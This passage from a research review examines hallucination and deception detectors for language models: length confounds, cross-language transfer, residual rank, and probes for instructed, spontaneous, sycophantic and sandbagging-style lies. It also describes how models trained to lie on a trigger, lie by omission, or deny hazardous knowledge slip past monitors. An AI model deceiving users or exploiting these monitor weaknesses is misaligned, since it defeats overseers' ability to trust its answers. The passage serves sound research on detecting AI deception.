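The judge's labels are also imperfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that over-represented cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. They found that 74% of the answers the judge marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE-L marked. Both methods would probably do better on a representative sample.

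None of the more than 200 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely work. Some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so the researchers may have chosen the sign of each score after seeing the labels. If so, the weaker AUROCs are slightly too high.

### How much of the signal is length

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral. The correlations were 0.763 and 0.803 for effective rank, and 0.436 and 0.631 for semantic entropy. The researchers don't say which dataset or prompt they used for these figures, so the correlations may not apply to every test in the table.

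A strong correlation with answer length makes sense for EigenScore, because longer answers can differ in wording in more ways and EigenScore rises with the number of distinct strings among the samples. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, which removes some of these differences and would explain why it depends less on length.

Wrong answers tend to be longer, even by the judge's labels, so EigenScore's correlation with length doesn't by itself make it useless. The researchers suggest that a model adds detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. But a user could measure length without access to hidden states. With the judge's labels, EigenScore beat the average length of the samples by 0.006 to 0.025 in three of the four comparisons and lost by 0.019 in the other. Semantic entropy beat it in all four, by 0.02 to 0.08.

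Length did much worse in a larger comparison. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers per combination and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. Its proposed score, which combines the average and the highest entropy of the next-token probabilities, beat length in 85% of the 80 combinations. The score's performance didn't differ significantly from that of EigenScore or effective rank, although it needs only one answer and no hidden states. These geometric scores may therefore measure more than length on some tasks.

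Villani and colleagues tested EigenScore on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight datasets. Its scores ranged from 0.567 on NQ-Open to 0.744 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.65. Perplexity, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, averaged 0.66.

### Other languages, datasets and models

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT, a supervised probe, on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. The highest AUROC was 0.725, from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, which is unsurprising because much of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. No other pair exceeded 0.61, and training on RAGTruth gave only 0.307 on HaluBench.

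*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a hallucination detector transfers between English and Arabic. The detector is a small neural network trained with labels from GPT-4o. Its inputs are those of the original HalluShift method, which are token probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters generated answers to questions from TruthfulQA, from an Arabic translation of it, and from HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The table gives the average AUROC across the models.

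| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the language lowered the detector's scores more than changing the dataset within Arabic did. Scores also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When transferred from English to Arabic, the detector scored 0.78 on Phi-4-mini and 0.43 on SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on many languages represent English and Arabic answers more similarly.

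These results are less precise than they look because each test set had only about 200 questions. Phi-4-mini's results on HalluScore imply that it answered just 9 of 206 correctly, and with so few correct answers, a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. To transfer between languages, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features using the whole test set, which requires no labels but does require a batch of answers in the new language.

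*FLaG* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its detector assumes that hallucinations have several distinct causes and sorts them into hidden groups. On four benchmarks, detectors trained on one dataset typically performed about as well on the others. FLaG also transferred between models, apparently more easily from base models than from instruction-tuned ones. Trained detectors therefore don't always transfer poorly, though they often do.

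CrossHallu and the tests on eleven extra models used a detector trained separately for each model, so they don't show whether a detector trained on one model would work on another. SAPLMA scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on HaluBench across all twelve of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's models, which shows that one can fit a useful probe to each of them.

A label-free formula has no trained weights to transfer, but its layer, sign and threshold still have to suit the new model, and earlier results suggest they may not. Local intrinsic dimension scored about 0.75 on Llama-2 but little better than chance on newer models, and Chain-of-Embedding sometimes ranked answers backwards.

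Methods that fit a direction without labels have also done poorly in comparisons. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) tested CCS and MIND on three collections of statements with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both mostly did worse than asking the model whether the statement was true.

In the broadest comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope, on 17 datasets covering tasks such as summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use, with full tests on four Llama and Qwen models. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them all under one protocol. A detector's effectiveness depended on both the task and the model. Access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but didn't reliably improve scores.

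### What a fair test needs

A fair test should use answers that the monitored model wrote itself. This avoids the wording cues in HaluEval and makes the comparison fair to methods such as EigenScore, which resample answers from the question.

People should label the answers, or a strong model should label them and people should check a sample. For example, Alansari and colleagues had an annotator label 180 answers without knowing GPT-4o's verdicts, and the annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them. Refusals need a separate category. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and with Llama on 5-shot SQuAD they made up more than a quarter of the supposed errors. "I don't know" is easy to recognise and isn't a false statement, so detecting it shouldn't count towards a detector's score. Li and colleagues exclude such answers.

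Researchers should report how well simple controls do on the same answers, such as answer length or a classifier trained only on the text of the question and answer. The classifier would reveal cues in the wording or subject. It also helps to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector based on a model's internal states, dividing the answers into four equal groups by length. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups, so length can't explain most of that detector's performance. The AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them.

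The researchers also need to fix the layer, the sign and the threshold before they see the test labels, and keep them the same across datasets and models. Some of the test data should mix subjects, because LLM-Check's hidden score failed on mixed subjects in Yeats and colleagues' experiment. The test set also has to be large enough, because with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a detector no better than chance will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. That range is wide enough to hide many of the differences between published methods.

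A test should have about the same share of errors as actual use, or researchers should at least adjust for the difference. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that HaluEval 2.0 deliberately keeps the questions most likely to cause hallucinations, which may overstate how common they are. AUROC doesn't change with the share of errors, but the share of flagged answers that are false alarms does. Suppose a fixed threshold catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If half of all answers are wrong, 75% of the flagged answers are errors, but if only 5% are wrong, the figure falls to 14%.

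## Whether the signals can tell a lie from an honest error

Hidden states could differ between lies and honest errors in two opposite ways. A model that lies about the capital of Australia has the right answer stored, so it isn't guessing, and signals that depend on uncertainty should not flag the lie. But the model also has to write a different answer. If it represents both answers at once, its hidden states may occupy more directions than usual, which a geometric score could detect. Raimondi and colleagues make a version of this argument for the D-Score.

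Both predictions could be true, since they concern different signals. If only the first is true, most label-free detectors will score lies about the same as true answers. They probably already do this with errors caused by misleading associations, since Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states for these errors overlap with those for correct answers.

### Do lies look uncertain?

Semantic entropy can't detect a lie that a model repeats in every sample, and it does little better on confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the scores within each group varied by more than that difference.

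*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested deception more directly by putting models in situations with an incentive to mislead someone, without telling them to. GPT-5-Nano flagged deceptive responses by examining the answer and the reasoning behind it. The paper then compared the average probability the model gave its own tokens with the model's reply when asked how likely its answer was to be true. The reply had an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 on two benchmarks with Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probability did worse with both models. With GPT-OSS-20B, it did better than the reply on one benchmark, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

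The effect of deception prompts on token probabilities also varied from model to model, so lying doesn't seem to raise or lower this kind of uncertainty reliably. This roughly fits the first prediction. Asking the model worked better and doesn't require access to hidden states.

For the second prediction, Huan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does extra computation when told to lie. A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its reply. Huan and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the hidden states at these tokens into word predictions at each layer. Possible lies about Australia's capital, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", appeared in the middle layers before the model had written anything. Switching off the feed-forward blocks at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. The tokens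 played no such role when the model answered honestly.

This extra work may be too small to change the overall shape of the hidden states. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate. Asad and colleagues also trained probes to detect deceptive responses from hidden states. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing. The signal might appear only when the model processes the finished answer.

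### Residual rank

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, makes the strongest case for the second prediction. The method uses residual rank, the share of the summed singular values that lies outside the largest eight:

$$\mathrm{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_n}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and the final score is the average over all layers. The score is near zero if eight directions are enough to describe the hidden states. Nyoma expects a lie to score higher because the stored truth and the false answer should compete for space.

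To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma compared three conditions:

- In the honest condition, a GPT-2 model answers a factual question correctly. Nyoma had fine-tuned it to give correct answers to normal questions and wrong ones when the prompt contains a trigger word.
- In the triggered lie, the same model gets the question with the trigger word and gives the wrong answer.
- The "naive liar" is a separate GPT-2 model that Nyoma fine-tuned only on the wrong answers. It gives the same wrong answer, supposedly without representing the right one.

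Nyoma then tested three chat models without any fine-tuning. In a roleplay prompt, Nyoma told each model that the correct answer was wrong in this story and to stay in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that a model stated correctly when asked plainly but falsely in the roleplay. For these models, Nyoma used genuine hallucinations in place of the naive liar.

| Model | Honest answer | Lie | Naive liar or hallucination | Pairs in which the lie scored higher |
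|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 25 of 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

On GPT-2, the naive liar scored about the same as the honest model, while the triggered lie scored more than twice as high. In the three chat models, lies scored higher than honest answers on every fact. On Phi-3-mini, every lie scored higher than every hallucination.

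Hallucinations scored higher than honest answers in all three chat models. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176 in the same unpaired test. Nyoma acknowledges that the score partly tracks difficulty or uncertainty in that model. A high score there could therefore mean either a lie or an honest error.

The roleplay prompt tells the model to lie, so Nyoma also devised a bluffing game. To win, the model must make the user believe something false, but it invents the falsehood itself. On 24 of 35 facts, Qwen2.5-7B could give the correct answer but lied, and Phi-3-mini did so on 11. Each lie scored higher than the model's truthful answer about the same fact in a cooperative version of the game, where the model was helping a teammate. Telling the model to make the lie sound natural didn't lower the score.

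### What else could raise the score

Residual rank rises with text length. If all the singular values are equal, the score is $1 - 8/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens, 0.38 for 13 and 0.80 for 40. Any text of eight tokens or fewer scores zero. Actual scores are lower because real singular values are far from equal, but a longer text still has more singular values outside the largest eight.

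This is a serious problem for the GPT-2 result, because only the lying condition contains the trigger word. A prompt and answer of 12 tokens has four singular values outside the largest eight. If the trigger word adds three tokens, that number rises to seven. The honest model and the naive liar both process the question without the trigger, and their scores are almost identical. A score that depended only on the text of the prompt would produce the same pattern. Nyoma could have checked this by giving the naive liar the trigger word too.

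It is also unclear whether the triggered answer is a lie. Smith and colleagues point out that training can hard-code false statements into a model's output that have little to do with its beliefs. Asad and colleagues found signs of this in larger models trained to answer falsely when a message contained a woman's name. When prompted to rate how likely their false answers were to be true, versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave averages of 0.84 and 0.87. Conversely, the naive liar's wrong answers may not be honest errors, because GPT-2 may have learned some of the correct answers in its original training, and fine-tuning on wrong ones doesn't necessarily erase them.

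The roleplay prompts are longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma controlled for length on Qwen2.5-1.5B by repeating the word "Note:" before each honest question until it had as many tokens as the roleplay prompt. The average honest score rose only from 0.160 to 0.179, while lies averaged 0.238 and still scored higher on all 20 facts. *Rift* concludes that length doesn't explain the difference.

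Repeating one word is a weak control, because it adds rows to the matrix but little variety. Suppose a text has 12 tokens whose hidden states all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Its residual rank is $1 - 8/12 = 0.33$. Adding 12 more tokens in new directions raises the score to $1 - 8/24 = 0.67$. But if the 12 extra tokens all have the same hidden state, they add just one singular value, $\sqrt{12} = 3.46$, and the score becomes

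$$1 - \frac{3.46 + 7}{3.46 + 12} = 0.32$$

which is slightly lower than before. The hidden states of a repeated word aren't exactly identical in practice, but they are probably much more alike than those of a varied sentence about a story and its characters. A better control would be an honest roleplay of the same length, in which the correct answer is also correct in the story.

The same padding almost completely reversed the result of another experiment in *Rift*. Nyoma trained a supervised probe to detect lies in one model and tested it on another, representing each hidden state by its cosine similarities to the hidden states of 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested on Phi-3-mini had an AUROC of 0.96, which fell to near zero when Nyoma padded the honest prompts. Phi-3-mini is unusually sensitive to the padding, so this may not show that length explains the original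 result. However, Phi-3-mini also produced the clearest separation by residual rank, and Nyoma didn't repeat the residual-rank length control on it.

The cooperative control in the bluffing game is stronger, because both versions of the prompt describe a game and *Rift* reports that their lengths nearly match. But only one version tells the model to make someone believe a falsehood. The score covers the prompt's tokens, so it could reflect that instruction rather than the lie. The discarded facts might have settled this if they included cases where the model knew the answer and told the truth despite the instruction to bluff. Nyoma could then have compared those honest answers with the lies under the same prompt.

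The very small p-values in *Rift* don't help rule out differences in the prompts as the explanation. A one-sided version of Nyoma's test gives its smallest possible p-value, $1/2^n$, when all $n$ pairs differ in the same direction. Nyoma reports exactly this minimum for the 34 pairs on Phi-3-mini ($6 \times 10^{-11}$) and for the 11 bluffs ($5 \times 10^{-4}$). These values show that the difference was consistent, but it would also be consistent if one prompt had more varied wording than the other.

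### From a pair to a single answer

The headline result of 100% accuracy comes from an easy task. The method receives two answers to the same question, one honest and one a lie, and picks the one with the higher residual rank. A monitor in actual use would have only one answer. Generating a second wouldn't solve the problem, because both might be honest or both might be lies.

Nyoma also reports an AUROC of 1.0 for several comparisons, so in each of them one threshold would separate all the lies from all the honest answers. But every lie in a test used the same kind of prompt. The average honest score was 0.117 on Phi-3-mini and 0.198 on Qwen2.5-7B, so the threshold would have to change with the model, and probably with the length and style of the conversation. Setting it would require known lies or at least a trusted sample of honest answers, as with anomaly scores.

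*Rift* also tests a second label-free signal in GPT-2 small, using the logit lens to count how many different words were the top prediction across the upper layers. The count was higher for lies, and it separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar with an AUROC of 0.97. It doesn't rise with the number of tokens as residual rank does, so it may be worth testing further. Here too, however, only the lying condition had the trigger word.

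*Rift* is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 7 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Some of its results are surprisingly good for such small models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes with labels to detect deceptive answers to factual questions. The probes performed no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion. The tasks differ, but a perfect label-free result on a 1.5-billion-parameter model is reason to suspect an easy cue in the prompt.

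### Lies that nobody asked for

Every lie that *Rift* uses to test residual rank follows a trigger or an instruction. Nyoma tried to elicit lies without either by putting social pressure on Qwen, but this worked for only one of 27 facts the model knew. A monitor would mostly have to detect uninstructed lies, and a much larger study of supervised detection shows how different these can be from instructed ones.

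*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios in which an AI system has sensitive information it may have a reason to hide. For example, a logistics system has information that an audit found explosives in its shipments, and a religious leader asks it whether donations are safe. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote both truthful and deceptive replies. The deceptive replies usually followed an extra instruction to deceive, but some came without one.

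The detector was a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state in the middle layer. For each scenario, the researchers checked whether it gave the deceptive reply a higher score than the truthful one. It did so for 90 to 100% of the instructed lies. For spontaneous lies, the figure depended on the model and on the detector's training data:

| Detector trained on | Spontaneous lies, 8B | Spontaneous lies, 70B |
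|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Ready-made replies | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the researchers used, the detector caught only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model. The overall AUROC was still high, at 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model, because spontaneous lies made up only 9% and 4% of their deceptive replies.

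Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle, and many worked by omission or euphemism. In the example about the explosives, the "deceptive" reply disclosed the audit finding in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector's scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. Some of these replies may not be lies. A language model judged which replies were deceptive, and the judge the researchers used to evaluate their trained models agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

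These results don't transfer directly to label-free scores. The detector was probably trained mostly on instructed lies, so it may have learned to recognise the instruction. A fixed formula such as residual rank avoids this problem because it has no training data. But residual rank would still have to differ between two replies that say almost the same thing, and an omission may create less conflict than a false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test any label-free geometric score on these replies, and *Rift* contains no comparable set of spontaneous lies.

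Supervised probes can do better with more labelled data. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on models that researchers had trained to lie, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) later used seven types of these models to compare two supervised probes. The earlier probe, trained on prompted answers about which country a city is in, had a median AUROC of 0.75. The new one, trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, reached 0.94. It also used six layers instead of one, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. *Did you lie?* cautions that checks on what a model believes provide only probabilistic evidence, so even these labels aren't certain.

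### Different kinds of lie

A lie can involve a false fact, a secret or a false denial of knowledge, and one probe may not detect them all. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on labelled examples of honest and deceptive text, then tested it on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This second probe used the hidden states after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

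| Kind of lie | General probe | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous science questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The general probe usually ranked denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than true answers, perhaps because the denials resemble ordinary safety refusals. The high scores in the last column show that the hidden states differ within each test set. However, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of prompt can rely on differences unrelated to lying.

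Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar failure with sycophantic lies on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to agree. Probes trained on true and false statements could separate true from false in definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so the different kinds share directions that training on one kind often doesn't find.

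Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can change a model's belief. An expert's disagreement is a good reason to change one's mind, so some of these answers might be honest errors.

Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant also seems to make sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. A label-free method that finds a good truth direction in one version could therefore miss these lies in the other.

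In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use different probes for different threats. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing the same factual statements with honest and dishonest instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

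The largest improvement was on questions from MASK, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. But the standard probe scored 0.984 on a game where the prompt tells the model to lie, and matching the instructions raised this by only 0.001. The 0.797 average is also inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset using its test labels. They found some support in synthetic tests where they knew the kind of deception in advance.

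Label-free scores don't learn one kind of lie from examples, so they avoid this problem. They may still need a different sign or threshold for each kind. Residual rank assumes that lies always score higher than honest answers, but a false denial such as "I don't know" has fewer tokens than an honest explanation, so it could easily score lower.

### High-variance directions under deceptive instructions

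Methods that look for the directions of greatest variance can also fail to separate true statements from false ones when the claims are varied. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge whether statements were true, under instructions to be honest, to be deceptive, or simply to answer. For simple statements about cities, the top two principal components of the hidden states separated true statements from false ones under all three instructions. For two more varied collections of claims, true and false statements overlapped completely in every layer.

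Honest and deceptive processing can still differ when the boundary between true and false statements disappears. Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's average internal features under each instruction. The deceptive instruction changed these features much more than switching between the honest and neutral ones did, even for the varied claims. Supervised probes could still predict whether the model would answer "true" or "false", so the information remained in the hidden states, but differences in vocabulary and sentence structure accounted for most of the variance.

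Keeping more components helps if labels are available to combine them, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that 100 principal components from the same model contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses on every dataset it tested. Boxo and colleagues also found that deception involves many directions, from about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger ones.

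Residual rank could in principle detect a signal spread out like this, because it adds up everything outside the eight largest directions. However, those directions come from the tokens of one text, while these studies compare many texts, so the two sets of directions may not match. The sum also includes all the smaller differences in wording and subject. To attribute a high score to a lie, a researcher would need an honest text with nearly the same wording, and a user who could get one for every answer would have little need for the detector.

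## What happens when training rewards a good score

Almost all results so far come from models that were not trained or filtered to score well on the detector. But a developer with a working detector will probably want to do more than flag suspect answers. They might have a model write ten answers and keep the one with the best score, or reward the model during training for answers that score well. Either use can weaken the correlation between the score and the truth.

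Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 30 wrong guesses and 10 confident mistakes. A detector always ranks the guesses as more suspicious than the correct answers but doesn't separate the confident mistakes from the correct answers. Its AUROC is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If the developer discards the 30 guesses, accuracy rises from 60% to 86%, but the detector's AUROC on the remaining answers is 0.5, so stricter filtering with the same score can't single out the last ten mistakes.

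Unlike choosing among finished answers, training on the score changes the model, so it may start to make high-scoring mistakes that it rarely made before. Training for some other purpose can also shift the hidden states and make a threshold set before that training inaccurate.

### Keeping the best of ten answers

Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times and get "Sydney" six times, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" once. Assume each city's hidden state has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other two. The average of the ten hidden states is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), or (0.88, 0.44, 0.15) when scaled to length 1.

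| Answer | Number of samples | Distance from the scaled average |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 6 | 0.48 |
| Canberra | 3 | 1.06 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1.31 |

A rule that keeps the answer nearest the average will keep "Sydney", the most common error. If these proportions are the model's true probabilities, a single random answer is right 30% of the time, but the answer this rule picks from ten is right only about 15% of the time. If the model instead answered "Canberra" 60% of the time, the same rule would raise accuracy from 60% to about 85%. Selection improves accuracy when the model usually gives the right answer and reduces it when the model usually repeats a wrong one.

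### Training on certainty

The closest well-studied case is reinforcement learning on a model's own certainty. Researchers usually train a model on mathematics by sampling several solutions, checking them against the known answer, and making the correct ones more likely. A certainty reward replaces the check with a number that needs no labels, such as the model's confidence or the share of samples that agree. One version rewards an answer for having the same meaning as other samples, which is close to training on semantic entropy.

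He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect of rewarding agreement with the majority. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If a round of training ran to completion, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

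Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a 60% chance of saying "Sydney" becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not Sydney is correct.

Real training takes only part of each step. He et al. state that the majority answer's probability still reaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and its probability rises at every step. But a probability that always rises could level off below 1, so the theorem seems to need a stronger condition.

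In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement among samples worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, the samples agreed more and more, but the rewards matched the correct answers less often and accuracy fell on three sets of competition problems. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

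They also compared five rewards, tuning each one separately:

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Answers that match most other samples | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the next token | Repetitive text |
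| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token scores 0.35, while a 100-token solution with 0.98 per token scores 0.13. Averaging can instead reward padding. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens with almost no entropy cuts the average to about 0.25. The two rewards that declined gradually lasted longest and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.

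He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward, to see whether training corrected errors or only strengthened existing preferences. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already favored. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training the model to strengthen a wrong answer to one problem could improve its answer to another. The researchers chose six problems where the highest-scoring solution was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. However, its answers to the same two had become correct when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

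### When rewarding confidence helps

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They rewarded low average entropy in six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. Such training might help only by teaching a model to put its answer where the grading program expects it, so they also trained each model with a reward for correct formatting alone.

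The table shows accuracy on two of the paper's five benchmarks. Training and testing used different questions for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used the same questions for MATH500, a set of competition problems, though the reward never used the correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, format | GSM8K, confidence | MATH500, before | MATH500, format | MATH500, confidence |
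|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.381 | 0.393 | 0.492 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.834 | 0.873 | 0.882 |

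Across the five benchmarks, the confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. But three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate test questions. On GSM8K, only Mistral gained more than 0.01 over the format reward, perhaps because most of the other models already did well.

About a third of the improvement did not depend on the confidence reward, because it also appeared when the rewards were random. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.502 on the five benchmarks before training, 0.528 after training with random rewards, and 0.577 after training with the confidence reward.

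The two studies are compatible, since He and colleagues also saw early gains, and a run that stops soon enough will end before the later decline. The number of problems also matters. When they trained for 600 steps, the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training on the 40 problems of a competition test set produced lasting gains in accuracy on those problems and on another competition. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a similar setup with their smaller benchmarks, which had as few as 30 questions.

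The outcome also depends on the starting model. With the majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions stayed stable, with more than 80% of its rewards matching the correct answers. This makes He and colleagues' description of the collapse as "inevitable" seem slightly too strong. Rewarding confidence can work for a long time if a model's confident answers are mostly right. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence can make their method "fail catastrophically".

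The score can stop detecting errors even when the model improves. In one test, He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the sampled answers to those problems largely agreed and every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on other competition problems had risen. The spread of answers on the 32 problems would have given little sign of error. Benchmark accuracy after training therefore doesn't show whether the reward still separates right answers from wrong ones.

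Certainty rewards cause a different problem in open-ended writing. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a writing model for text to which a fine-tuned copy assigned high probability. The model's scores rose on most of the writing benchmarks, but its text became more formulaic and less varied, because the reward at each position is highest when the model picks the most probable token. This loss of variety is a problem because good essays should differ from one another, even though correct answers to a mathematics problem can all agree.

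Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. In an experiment by He and colleagues that fits this view, models combined numbers to reach a target and then checked their own arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the combination. The checks became less accurate around step 200 of training but then recovered, and the models' real success rate kept rising. Geometric scores are more like certainty rewards than this kind of check, because they come from the hidden states that training changes.

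### Training on hidden-state geometry

At least one geometric signal has served directly as a reward. Latent-GRPO, the method in *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), has a model write eight solutions to each problem, takes the final token's hidden state from each, and scales it to length 1. It rewards solutions whose hidden states lie close to the group's centre, which it finds by repeatedly averaging the hidden states, giving less weight each time to those far from the previous centre.

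This weighting makes the majority count for even more. In the example about Australia's capital, "Sydney" has 60% of the weight in the first average and about 99% in the second. The method then rescales the rewards so that the nearest solution gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. Unless all eight hidden states are identical, some solution gets the full reward even when every solution is wrong.

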